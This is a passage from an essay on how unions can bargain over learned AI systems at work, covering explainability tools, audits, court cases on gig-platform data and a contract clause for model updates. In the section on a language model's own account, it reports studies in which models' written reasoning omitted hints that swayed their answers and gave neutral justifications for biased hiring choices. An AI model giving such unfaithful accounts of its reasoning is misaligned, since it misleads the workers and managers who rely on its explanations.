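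Unions continued to negotiate about computers, but Bødker and Kyng complain that the unions came to treat them as "business as usual", like wages and working hours, without much attention to alternatives. The complaint is fair insofar as bargaining over computers, unlike bargaining over wages, requires technical knowledge. A club that negotiates a computer system as routine can miss what is most important about it. A union official might still consider routine bargaining a success, since the Iron and Metal researchers had wanted the clubs to handle technology without outside help.

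On this evidence, the projects changed the rules more than how most clubs used them. The rules were permanent and covered whole countries, but the knowledge needed to use them depended on courses, research grants and a few committed people. Norwegian surveys still find low participation when employers introduce AI, which would fit this pattern even if the technology had not changed.

### Five conditions

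The study groups, the agreements and the design project all relied on some of the following conditions:

1. Somebody can describe the system before it arrives.
2. Management makes a decision that the union can bargain over.
3. What the two sides agreed on stays the same afterwards.
4. The employer controls the design.
5. The skill stays with the workers.

In the 1980s, only the ability to describe a system in advance was fairly secure. Members often could not use the descriptions, as UTOPIA's typographers found with their diagrams, and employers sometimes withheld them. But the rules existed in writing, and an expert who read them could work out the consequences. Bødker and Kyng recall a planning system in the Iron and Metal project that would inevitably have led to more overtime because of how it was built. A club that knew this could object to a specific feature. With a learned model, the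 expert may have no such rules to read.

Clausen and Langaa Jensen reported in 1990 that it was hard to identify when decisions about workplace computers were made. A firm might choose its hardware one year and its software the next, while consultants settled the details in between. At the labour inspectorate in Aarhus there was a clear decision, but headquarters made it, with little involvement from the local committee. If unions today complain that AI enters the workplace gradually, through many small choices, the complaint is partly an old one. Learned models add a new problem because a system can start to behave differently without anyone at the workplace having decided anything.

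Programs changed too. Bjerknes and Bratteteig expected computer systems to change after installation, and argued that firms should plan for continuous redesign in which users had a say. Their FIRE project of 1992–94 dealt with this. But a program's rules changed only when somebody rewrote it, and the union could demand to hear about the change. Until then, the program that ranked the nurses for Thursday night would treat the same facts the same way each week. The agreement between union and employer could be out of date, but both sides could find out when and why.

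Employers had never fully controlled the design. Firms that developed their own systems, as the Swedish railways did with ISA-KLAR, could change them if the union persuaded them to. Firms that bought finished products often could not, which is why UTOPIA was started. Bødker and Kyng recall that at one factory in the Iron and Metal project, workers could not program the new computer-controlled machine tools on the shop floor. A local agreement could not add a function that the manufacturer had left out. Renting a general-purpose model increases this dependence because the provider can change the model, whereas a firm that bought a machine tool kept the same machine until it chose to replace it.

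The unions worried most about the condition that skill stays with the workers, and it was already failing. The same machine tools took programming away from the shop floor and gave it to other people, and page make-up was moving from typographers to journalists. But to put a skill into a program, someone first had to write it out as rules or steps, as the railways did with repair work for ISA-KLAR. Typographers could not state the rules of good layout, so programmers could not simply write them into a machine. A learned model does not need the rules if it has enough finished pages to learn from.

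## What a union can learn about a model it cannot read

Some of the software that firms rent to measure their employees' work uses learned models. The researcher Sandy Gould argues that these models "simply cannot produce explanations in terms that can be debated", in a chapter of Ponce Del Castillo (2024), *Artificial intelligence, labour and society*, a book from the European Trade Union Institute. Gould's argument comes close to the view that a right to a plain description of a large learned model is empty because nobody can describe the model.

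The conclusion depends on three premises. The first, that nobody wrote the rules the model follows, is true. The second, that no method can recover the model's reasons afterwards, is too strong, because such methods exist, though they are less reliable than they look. The third, that a union has nothing to bargain with unless it knows those reasons, is wrong, because unions have always bargained over decisions whose reasons they could not see. Gould remarks that an MRI scan of a manager would not show why the manager had chosen a piece of software. Stewards could not see a head nurse's reasons for assigning shifts either, but they could notice when the same people worked every Christmas.

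### What the documents show

Even when nobody can state a model's rules, the supplier and the employer should be able to say what it is for, which facts about people go into it, who sees the results and where the training data came from. From one page of documentation, Kari's steward would learn that the roster model uses four facts about each nurse, including the number of shifts refused. The steward could demand that the hospital leave refusals out and train the model again, without knowing that the parameter for refusals was −0.4. From a summary of the training data, the steward would also learn that the model was trained on five years of the head nurse's choices. The steward might remember how the head nurse treated people who argued, and suspect that the model reproduces that treatment.

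A union could make Gould's main complaint from documents like these. Monitoring software mostly records what a computer can easily record, such as which window is open or how many emails someone sends, and suppliers sell the result as a measure of productivity. A union does not need the formula to object that the number of emails sent is a poor measure of an engineer's work. Gould also suggests that some firms rent the software because they don't know how to measure the work themselves. That is harder for a union to deal with, because an employer who does not understand the product can pass on little more than the supplier's marketing material.

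A list of inputs can also mislead a union, because a model may infer what the list leaves out. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models anonymised CVs and asked which applicants to interview. When a CV mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black college, the models' decisions became biased by race, although no CV stated the applicant's race. If the hospital removed refusals from the roster model's inputs, the model might likewise use some other fact that parents of small children have in common as a substitute.

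The documents also have to reach the union. Kuldova and Rudningen (2024), in *Algorithmic Governance and Co-determination in Norway*, interviewed white-collar workers and union representatives in finance and the news media. The representatives did not know which systems their employers had or how managers used them, partly because the systems came from many suppliers and exchanged data with each other. The Finance Sector Union did better than most. Its clubs commonly have company-level agreements on performance measurement and the use of data, which help them stop uses they find unacceptable, though Kuldova and Rudningen add that these agreements can be difficult to enforce. But a steward can check how a manager uses a number without understanding how the software produced it.

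### Explanations of single decisions

A steward who disputes one decision will want to know the reasons for it. Feature-attribution methods address this by dividing the model's result among its inputs. SHAP, the most widely used, applies a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who contributed different amounts. It starts from the average result, adds the facts about one person in every possible order, and credits each fact with the average change it makes to the result.

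In the toy roster model, suppose the staff have on average worked two nights in the past four weeks and served seven years, that 40 percent are part-time, and that refusals average 0.1 per person per year. The average score is then −0.75, and Kari's is −0.2, which is 0.55 higher. Her part-time status accounts for 0.36 of the difference, her shorter service for 0.15 and her lack of refusals for 0.04. Her nights add nothing because she has worked the average number.

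This calculation explains why Kari scored higher than the average nurse, but the dispute is about why she got Thursday night and Bjørn did not. Her score is 1.25 higher than Bjørn's, and refusals account for 0.40 of that, nearly a third. From the first calculation alone, the steward could reasonably conclude that refusals hardly matter. Both calculations are correct, so an employer who chooses the comparison can make an awkward input look unimportant without saying anything false.

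Different methods can also disagree about the same model. LIME, another common method, slightly alters the facts of a case many times, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares it with SHAP on a system for judging credit risk. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' top ten, but LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A worker who received either list would learn roughly which facts mattered, but not which mattered most. The system also left out more than a quarter of the evidence by passing only the top four inputs to the language model that wrote the explanation.

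Retraining can also change which input an explanation ranks as most important. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, which tend to move together. If the lender trains the model twenty times on the same data from different random starting points, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. It also gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order.

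Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the explanations and report a tie where the inputs can't be separated. This would honestly answer a union that asked what such models generally rely on. It would be less useful to Kari, because the hospital made Thursday's roster with only one of the 25. For that model, SHAP does compute what it is meant to compute, as Caraker and colleagues stress. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) is more critical of SHAP. It reviews many cases, across several kinds of model, in which SHAP scores could mislead the people who rely on them, and calls for a reassessment of the main conclusions in the many studies that used the tool.

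None of these methods can show why the model learned what it did. An attribution can show the steward that refusals lowered Bjørn's score by 0.40, but not whether the head nurse was punishing people or sparing them. Gould makes the same point about explanation tools in general, which may describe a connection but not why it exists. A steward can use an attribution as a reason to ask the hospital about refusals, but should not accept it as proof that they didn't matter.

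### A language model's own account

If the ward manager uses a general-purpose model, they can simply ask it for an explanation. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is called faithful if it mentions what actually influenced the answer. To test for this, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark about which answer the user prefers. If the model switches to that option, the hint influenced the answer, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

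Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public parameters, using 498 questions. The worst model mentioned the hint in its reasoning for 39.7 percent of the answers the hint influenced, and the best did so for 89.9 percent. Across all the models, the rate for hints about the user's opinion was 53.9 percent, which matters at work, where the user is usually a manager. Young set out to extend a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

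What a steward can learn also depends on which text they see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced, from 12 such models. The hint appeared in the preliminary reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4 percent of cases, and in neither in 11.8 percent, so someone who read only the answers would have learned of the influence about a third of the time. A union that asks for a model's explanations should ask for the preliminary reasoning too.

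These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Exam questions with planted hints are also very different from rosters, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. Still, the models differ so much that a good result for one is little evidence about another.

Karvonen and Marks's hiring test is closer to working life. The models' interview decisions differed by candidates' race and sex, but the models gave neutral-sounding justifications in their written reasoning, so someone reading one justification at a time would not have noticed the difference.

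A model's stated reason can still be useful if the employer adopts it. Suppose the model writes that Kari got the night shift because part-time staff should have the first chance at extra shifts, and the hospital endorses this rule. The union can then hold the hospital to it next month, whether or not the rule affected the model's output.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computation inside a model instead of the text it produces. Barez, Wu and colleagues surveyed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026). They warn that the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it may widen as models grow. They think it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and list false confidence based on partial understanding among the risks. The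 work is also slow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the shortage of human labour the field's most pressing challenge, and describes researchers now using language models to propose and test meanings for millions of internal features.

A union cannot get a full description of a model this way, but researchers can sometimes answer a narrow question very well. Karvonen and Marks used artificial cases to record a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, for people of different races and sexes. The difference between two groups' average activations gave them a direction inside the model that corresponded to race or to sex. While the model judged applicants, they shifted its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. Gaps in interview rates, which had been as high as 12 percentage points, usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5.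 Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than half a percent for two of the models and by 1 to 3.7 percent for a third type.

Karvonen and Marks found one influence on the models' judgments of applicants and largely removed it, without needing to know how the models made those judgments. A union could ask a supplier for similar work on part-time status or age. But somebody has to think of an influence before anyone can test for it, and five years of rosters may contain some that neither side would suspect. Outsiders can do such work only when the model's parameters are public.

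### Judging the model by its results

A behavioural audit avoids most of these difficulties because it judges a model by its outputs on chosen or recorded cases. To test a chosen case, the steward can take last week's roster, change Bjørn's one refusal to none and run the model again. His score rises from −1.45 to −1.05, so the refusal had lowered it by 0.40. If the steward repeats this for a few hundred invented nurses, the union will know fairly well how much a refusal lowers a score, without anyone reading the model's parameters.

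Researchers have used this method widely on hiring. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tests 29 language models across 177 occupations. The models favoured female and Black applicants and penalised disabled ones. These effects were weak after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, but grew in the alignment stage, when developers train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. A union that tested only for bias against women would have found none and could have missed the harm to disabled members.

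A test with chosen cases can also fail because it is too simple. Karvonen and Marks first used the plain setting of earlier studies, in which an instruction not to discriminate was enough to keep bias low. They then added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a rule to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The same instructions no longer worked, and gaps of up to 12 points appeared. An audit should therefore use the employer's own instructions and settings, which a supplier's test certificate is unlikely to cover.

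#### How many people an audit needs

Recorded cases come from real use, but there may be too few of them. Suppose a model at a manufacturing company flags workers for a talk about their performance. It flags 10 percent of one group and 15 percent of another, say day workers and shift workers. The union wants to know how many people it must examine to detect such a gap reliably. The usual formula for the number in each group is

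*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The terms in square brackets measure how much the rates vary by chance from one sample to the next. The 1.96 limits false alarms: if the model treated both groups alike, the test would report a gap only 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With these rates the formula gives

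7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

so the union needs about 680 people in each group, or 1,360 altogether. The size of the gap matters most, because the formula squares it. A gap half as large would take roughly four times as many people.

At a plant with 100 people in each group, an audit could reliably detect only a much larger gap, roughly 10 percent against 25 percent. It would miss the gap between 10 and 15 percent about four times in five. Management could then truthfully report that the audit had found no significant difference, and the shift workers might take this as good news, though it would be very weak evidence that there was no gap.

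A national union can pool records from many plants to get a larger sample than one plant could provide. Fourteen plants with 50 people in each group would provide 700 people per group, if they all used the same model in the same way. The national union would collect the records and do the statistics, and the clubs would take the findings to their own managers. DUE divided the work similarly when it taught local unionists on centrally organised courses.

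Pooling data from several plants can make a model look biased when it isn't. Suppose the model flags 20 percent of workers at plant A and 5 percent at plant B, with no difference between shift and day workers at either plant. If plant A has 400 shift workers and 100 day workers, and plant B has the reverse, the combined figures show that the model flagged 17 percent of shift workers and 8 percent of day workers. A union relying on those figures would accuse the model of a bias that exists in neither plant. It has to compare the groups within each plant before combining the results.

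The figure of 680 assumes groups of equal size. If only one worker in ten belongs to the group with the higher rate, the union needs about 430 people from that group and 3,900 from the other. This makes it hard to detect unfair treatment of small minorities, who may need the audit most.

The sample size in the formula is also a number of people, not decisions. If the model judges 68 people in each group ten times each, the union has 680 decisions per group, but someone it flags in January will probably be flagged again in February. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *r* measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 to 1. With *r* at 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, and the 680 decisions are worth only about 124 independent ones. A supplier's audit of a million decisions may therefore cover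 rather few people.

Even a large, well-designed audit cannot show why a model flags one group more often than another. If the model counts late arrivals, and the first bus reaches the factory ten minutes after the early shift begins, early-shift workers will be flagged more often. Management can say that the model is recording real lateness, and the log will not include bus times. The employer may also have no record of who is disabled or has small children, so the union may have to ask its members. But a union can negotiate without first proving discrimination. A gap that management can't explain is reason enough to demand a change, and if the bus explains it, the two sides can bargain over when the shift starts.

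### Examinations by and for workers

Workers' organisations have already examined systems they could not read, mostly at companies that assign work through an app. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, examined Uber's pay in the United Kingdom. It was a collaboration with Worker Info Exchange, which helps drivers obtain their data. Under data protection law, each driver can demand a copy of the data Uber holds about them, and 258 drivers shared theirs, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

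The researchers never saw Uber's pricing model. They worked from the 40 to 45 files in a typical response, which did not link payments to trips, so they matched the two by timestamp. They also met 15 drivers to decide what to measure. Drivers cared about the time they spent waiting for work, which Uber does not count as working time, so the researchers calculated hourly pay with and without that time.

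Uber took a fixed 25 percent of each fare until 2023, when it introduced "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip. The company maintained that its average share had not changed, and the audit found that the mean was still 25 percent. But the median had risen to 29 percent, Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, and its share was largest on the expensive trips. Hourly pay, counting waiting time and adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour.

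A plain description of the system could accurately have said that Uber keeps 25 percent on average, but the drivers learned what was happening to them from the outputs. Binns and colleagues note that the drivers had volunteered and may have had more trouble with Uber than most, and that a year of data on Uber's share was missing. They also could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from other changes, such as a growing number of drivers.

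The method can also serve ordinary bargaining. The European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research studied ride-hailing and food delivery in Austria, France and Spain and showed that unions can use workers' own data to monitor parts of a collective agreement, though workers in all three countries had difficulty exercising their data rights. According to the American digital rights group EFF, the European Trade Union Confederation urges unions to learn to analyse system logs themselves. EFF also mentions UberCheats, an app that checked the mileage Uber had paid for.

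#### The Foodinho app

In Italy, regulators and activists looked for what a company had left out of its descriptions. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, ranked its couriers with a score that decided who could book working hours first. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, inspected the company and found that its notice to couriers did not mention the ranking. The Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* records a fine of €2.6 million in June 2021. The Garante also ordered the company to check regularly that its algorithms' results were accurate and fair, which amounts to a compulsory behavioural audit. The company could comply without being able to explain the algorithms.

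The activist group Tracking Exposed became interested in Glovo in 2019, when the company suspended some couriers in Turin after a strike. The group took the couriers' app apart to see what data it handled and where that data went. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo*, the group found a second rating that couriers could not see and that matched none of the company's published scores. It also found that the app sent couriers' locations to Google and other companies outside working hours.

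The group could show that the hidden rating existed and was active, but not what Glovo used it for, because that happened on the company's own computers. Glovo declined to comment. Examining an app can show what goes into a system, but not the model itself.

The examination took years, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders*. The Garante rejected the group's first evidence in 2022 because it was too old, then accepted new evidence in 2023 from Reversing Works, the group's successor. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million over the data of more than 35,000 couriers and required trained staff to verify decisions made by algorithms, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). The investigators were specialists and had a €44,500 grant from the Digital Freedom Fund.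 Reversing Works' *Reverse engineering per le masse* ("Reverse engineering for the masses") describes workers and unions as often unprepared for the power that algorithms involve.

#### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam courts

Drivers for Uber and the taxi company Ola asked courts in Amsterdam to make the companies explain particular decisions. The drivers belonged to the App Drivers and Couriers Union and had the support of Worker Info Exchange. Uber had dismissed several of the drivers for alleged fraud and given only general descriptions of their data. In April 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary. Uber also had to give the driver the data in a machine-readable form.

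The companies also had to disclose the profiling behind their "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles". Privacy International reports this in *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, a headline that misdescribes a case about data. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the dismissals, but the court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court Chambers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold relevant information.

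In October 2023 a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had still not explained two of the dismissals, according to the union ADCU's statement, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. But the court accepted Uber's explanation to a third driver, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*.

The accepted explanation is evidence that an automated decision can be described well enough for a worker to contest it. But the court asked only for the reasons in a particular case, not a full account of the system. A dismissal for fraud may also rest on a few recorded events, such as trips that the company thinks a driver faked. A model that combines hundreds of small influences into a pay rate would be much harder to explain to the same standard. The published accounts don't establish that the Dutch or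 Italian systems were learned models.

These examinations all concerned app companies, where every decision leaves a record. The Norwegian bank clerks and journalists in Kuldova and Rudningen's study also work with systems that collect a lot of data, but their representatives were still trying to find out what those systems were.

### Could workers ever read the program?

A defender of the collective resource approach might reply that the mechanics at Örebro could not read program code either. They relied on researchers, and much of what their study group discovered, such as the missing spare parts, had nothing to do with the computer. A union today could hire a statistician where it once needed a programmer. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks bargaining over computers ever required the members themselves to understand the software.

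The comparison fails because an expert can find out less about a learned model than about written rules. Someone who read the ward's three written rules could work out who would get a night shift in a situation that had never occurred. An auditor who has tested the roster model on a thousand cases knows how it treats those cases but has to guess about unusual ones. Two programmers who read the rule about ties will agree that Kari gets Thursday night, whereas the explanation methods SHAP and LIME identified different inputs as the most important to one credit model.

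The union could also see from the written rules what to demand. An audit that finds a gap of five points shows that something needs to change, but not what. The union then has to make a demand about the result, such as that the hospital stop using the model if part-time staff get more than a certain share of the night shifts.

The expert's warning may also come later than it would with a program. An audit of recorded cases has to wait until the model has judged enough people, perhaps 1,360, and by then some will already have lost shifts or jobs. Testing the model on chosen cases avoids this delay, and a steward with access to the roster model could run more of them in a day than the Örebro group could have worked through in its fifteen months.

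The old bargain gave stewards the documentation but not that access. To check a learned model before the hospital buys it, Kari's steward would need to run it for a few days on the ward's own rosters, with help from someone who knows how to design the test. A data agreement would probably have to grant this access explicitly.

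## Bargaining over a system that keeps changing

Suppose Kari's steward gets to run the roster model on the ward's own rosters, finds little wrong with it and agrees to the purchase. A month later the supplier may replace the model. The collective resource approach worked best when management made a decision the union could bargain over, and when what they agreed on then stayed the same. Learned systems weaken both conditions, which causes trouble even for strong, well-prepared clubs.

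### Boliden

The Swedish mining company Boliden has such a club, whose members belong to Unionen, Sweden's largest union for white-collar employees in private firms. Feldbaum (2026) reports in *AI kommer i små steg* ("AI comes in small steps") that they are used to negotiating AI systems with the employer. When Boliden moved to the personnel system Workday, the club negotiated every detail and took part in the reference groups, according to its elected representative Andreas Mårtensson. It also negotiated over a positioning system, so that management could not use it to monitor individuals or comment on their toilet breaks.

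The club was involved before the systems arrived and won a limit on one specific use, which would have pleased the unions of the 1970s. But Mårtensson finds it harder to work with the employer on what happens afterwards, because it is difficult to know which small steps call for negotiation. He asks whether, after five years of updates, a system is still the one the club negotiated.

He gives the example of Microsoft Teams. After a week of training, a new representative knows that the employer must negotiate over a reorganisation or the appointment of a manager. It is less clear what to do if Teams starts showing where people are. The Boliden club had bargained over this kind of information when it came with a positioning system, but in Teams it would come as an update to a program the firm already had.

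Feldbaum doesn't say whether Workday or the positioning system at Boliden uses learned models. Mårtensson's question applies to any software that a supplier keeps updating, but learned models can also change in ways that wouldn't appear in any update notice.

### How a system changes after the agreement

The most familiar change is an update from the supplier. If the update is to a conventional program, an expert with access to the code can compare the two versions and find, for example, a new rule for breaking ties. Comparing two versions of a large learned model shows only that millions of numbers have changed slightly. The supplier may promise "improved accuracy" in the release note without stating which workers will be assigned more night shifts.

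The hospital may also ask the supplier to retrain the model so that it keeps up with changes on the ward. The supplier then adds the past year's rosters to the training data, but the model drew up those rosters and the head nurse mostly accepted them. They contain even more cases in which people who had refused a shift did not get the night. Because the model is now partly learning from its own earlier choices, the number for refusals could go from −0.4 to −0.6.

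New features can change what existing software does without changing the model. Suppliers often switch them on for every customer, so the employer makes a decision only if somebody notices the feature and wants to turn it off.

With a general-purpose model, the ward manager can change the system by editing its instructions. Adding "give priority to flexible staff" takes a minute and could reassign more night shifts than a year of updates. But this is one of the easier changes to bargain over, because someone at the workplace writes it in ordinary Norwegian.

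Finally, there is drift, when the model stays the same but the circumstances change. Suppose the head nurse used to phone people about extra shifts, and hardly anyone refused. The hospital then introduces an app that offers every open shift to everyone, and a nurse taps "no" four times. The same model takes 0.4 off her score for each recorded refusal, a total of 1.6, which is as much as if she had worked five extra nights in the past month. She may get hardly any more night shifts, or the extra pay that goes with them.

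A written rule that subtracted 0.4 for each refusal would have had the same effect, so drift is not unique to learned models. But a steward who had read such a rule could have raised it when the hospital announced the app.

### Tools that nobody introduced

Sometimes management never makes even an initial decision. An employee starts using a general assistant, finds it helpful, and colleagues follow. In *Kunstig intelligens i kunnskapsarbeid og samspillet med den norske modellen* ("Artificial intelligence in knowledge work and the interplay with the Norwegian model"), a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF for Akademikerne, Kamsvåg, Andersen and Landmark (2025) describe a phase of experimentation. Some workplaces test AI in a planned way, while in others individual employees drive its use out of curiosity.

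In Sweden, about half of the graduates surveyed by the union Akavia use AI regularly at work, up from 13 percent in 2023. But six in ten white-collar employees in the private sector have no clear rules for AI, and one in three say there are no rules at all, according to Green (2026), *6 av 10 tjänstemän i privat sektor saknar tydliga AI-regler*.

An employer in this position can say in good faith that it has introduced nothing and so has nothing to negotiate. A Swedish union can still create a decision point by demanding talks itself. It can propose rules on what information staff may enter and whether managers may count how often each person uses the assistant.

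Bargaining would be difficult because the union would be negotiating partly over its own members' habits. Many of the professionals in the SINTEF survey found AI very useful, mainly because it saved time. A steward who asks for limits may get little support until managers build the time saved into their plans and the pace of work rises.

Assistants also affect the union's own work. Hanssen (2026), in *Kunstig intelligens*, interviewed Signe Kroken and Eivind Norum, who represent the union NTL at the Norwegian University of Life Sciences. Staff there already use AI to write meeting minutes. Norum questions whether this is wise in meetings where management informs the stewards or negotiates with them, since sensitive matters often come up. He also worries about assistants such as Microsoft Copilot that connect to email. Many employees have archives going back ten or fifteen years, including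 correspondence about union work, and he doubts that the stewards would notice if a tool gained access to it.

Both stewards complain that they have too little insight into the technology and too little control over it, though neither objects to the technology itself. Their complaint matters for the collective resource approach because a union needs some privacy to build up its own knowledge. The study group at Örebro could hardly have prepared its case against ISA-KLAR if the railways had been able to search its notes.

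### How many clubs negotiate

Unionen's latest economic report is based partly on survey interviews with 468 of the union's clubs. Employers have introduced AI in 83 percent of them, according to Kollega's *Unionen* (2026), an article in the union's magazine for members. Feldbaum reports that 16 percent have discussed or negotiated the introduction, or plan to negotiate it.

Kollega instead reports that 16 percent *of those* clubs have negotiated. Sixteen percent would be about 75 of all 468 clubs, or about 62 of the clubs with AI. Feldbaum's fuller version also counts clubs that have only talked about AI or plan to negotiate, so the share that has completed negotiations is probably lower. On either reading, at least four in five clubs with AI at work have done none of these things.

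A year earlier, 14 percent of Unionen's clubs said that co-determination, consultation or even a discussion had come before the introduction of AI (Linder, 2026, *AI, produktivitet och MBL 2.0*). The difference between 14 and 16 percent is too small to mean much, since a sample of this size can be off by about three points either way and the questions were probably not identical. Meanwhile AI kept spreading, and in autumn 2025 Unionen (2025) reported that three in four had introduced it or planned to.

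In Norway, a survey by Kamsvåg and colleagues in the winter of 2025 found that fewer than a third of shop stewards were involved in choosing, developing or introducing AI. Some employers brought stewards in at the idea stage, others only during installation or not at all. In Akademikerne's survey of June 2026, only one in four respondents said that union representatives had not been involved. This does not necessarily mean that participation has improved, because many employees don't know whether their employer consulted their steward, and those employees would probably not report a lack of consultation.

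Tobias Lundquist, Unionen's acting chief economist, told Kollega that he could only guess why so few clubs negotiate, but suggested that AI has come quickly and clubs find it hard to understand what it involves. Unionen's 2024 report had found no apparent resistance among employers, and Lundquist thinks the clubs have simply not raised the matter. He doubts that local representatives are equipped to negotiate over AI, except in larger firms and in industries that already have the knowledge. Feldbaum similarly reports that the clubs that negotiate are often large and influential, and are more likely to take part in evaluating the system afterwards.

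In Sweden, an employer must invite the union to negotiate before making an important change. If employers don't mind negotiating and still don't invite the local union clubs, they either regard AI as unimportant or neglect their duty to negotiate. The finance union Finansförbundet (2026) found that most of the employees it surveyed thought their employer lacked a clear strategy for AI, and that employers seldom involved staff in decisions about introducing it. An employer without a strategy may not realise that it is making an important change.

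### An old problem and a new one

These figures mostly concern the introduction of AI, before the systems are updated or drift. A union club that was never consulted about a purchase has the same problem that Danish researchers described in 1990. They found that unions could not identify when management made its decision.

Finding that moment doesn't guarantee influence either. Martin Linder, who chaired Unionen from 2015 to 2023, describes a common routine under the Swedish Co-determination Act (MBL). The personnel department shows the union slides that top management has already seen. A week later the union comments at its regular meeting, the comments go into the minutes, and both sides sign. Linder thinks both sides would often say this process works well. When he was a union representative at Volvo, people joked that MBL stood for *Mest Bestämmer Leif* ("Leif mostly decides"), after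 the chief executive, Leif Johansson.

Most unions seem to treat AI like any other change. Feldbaum sent a questionnaire to the twelve unions in the white-collar confederation TCO, and six replied. Viktor Källqvist of Finansförbundet summed up the union's approach as sticking to good old principles, by which changes call for consultation. This approach is sound when somebody proposes a change, but less helpful when a model has been retrained on rosters it produced, or when an assistant has spread from one employee to another, because nobody has proposed anything.

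The old problem is therefore more urgent for most clubs, and more training and firmer use of existing rights would help. The new problem mainly affects clubs like the one at Boliden, which have already done what the collective resource approach recommends.

### A clause that reopens the talks

One remedy is to agree in advance which changes bring the two sides back to the table. The ward's agreement might contain the following clause:

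1. The hospital shall call the union to negotiations before it uses a changed system, if the change
   - gives the system a new task or applies it to a new group of employees,
   - adds a new kind of information about employees,
   - produces a new score, ranking or prediction about individuals, or
   - alters more than 5 percent of the assignments in the reference test.
2. In the reference test, the system assigns last year's 1,460 night shifts again. The hospital compares the result with that of the version the parties last agreed on.
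3. New written instructions count as a change to the system.
4. The hospital may install a security correction at once, but must tell the steward the same day.
5. Until the negotiations end, the hospital shall keep the earlier version or make the rosters by hand.

The number 1,460 assumes four nurses on each of 365 nights.

Suppose the supplier first sends a **security patch** that stops outsiders from reading the rosters. The patch adds no task, information or ranking, and all 1,460 assignments stay the same. The hospital installs it the same afternoon and informs the steward. The clause works less well if the supplier bundles the patch with a new model. The hospital must then either leave the rosters exposed or use a model that nobody has negotiated. The parties could let the hospital install the package and start talks within a week, but by then the new model would already be making rosters.

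The next change is a **new model version**, which the supplier has trained on rosters from forty hospitals. It has the same task and uses the same information, but 131 of the 1,460 assignments change, or 9 percent, so the hospital has to negotiate. It would not have to if only 4 percent had changed. The clause compares each version with the one the parties agreed on rather than the previous one, because five updates of 4 percent each could together alter up to a fifth of the roster. This gives a rough answer to Mårtensson's question about whether it is still the same system.

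The threshold has two weaknesses. Five percent of the 1,460 night assignments is 73 nights. The 60 employees work about 24 nights each, so an update could take away a whole year's nights from three people without triggering the clause. The parties would need a second limit on how much any one person's share may change. A general-purpose model may also produce different rosters from the same facts. If two runs of the agreed version differ in 4 percent of the assignments, a 5 percent limit would cause frequent false alarms. The hospital should run the test several times before the parties set the limit.

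In the third update, the supplier switches on a "reliability" list that ranks nurses by how often they accept extra shifts. The reference test shows no difference, because the model assigns every shift as before, but the hospital still has to negotiate because the list ranks individuals. A clause that relied only on the test or covered only new models would have missed this change.

The hospital might argue that the list is a summary of existing data, not a ranking. Under the Co-determination Act, the union's reading of certain co-determination agreements stands until the parties or a court settles the dispute. A Norwegian union would probably have to write such a rule into the clause, and the employer would want something in return.

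Even a well-written clause depends on people noticing changes and caring about them. If the supplier updates the system every two weeks, the ward will have 26 tests a year. A computer can run them, even every night in case the supplier updates the system without saying so. But somebody must read the results, and talks that happen too often could turn into the routine that Linder describes. The test also cannot detect drift, because it always uses last year's facts, so it would show nothing unusual after the hospital introduced the app that multiplied refusals.

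### Reviews, trials and logs

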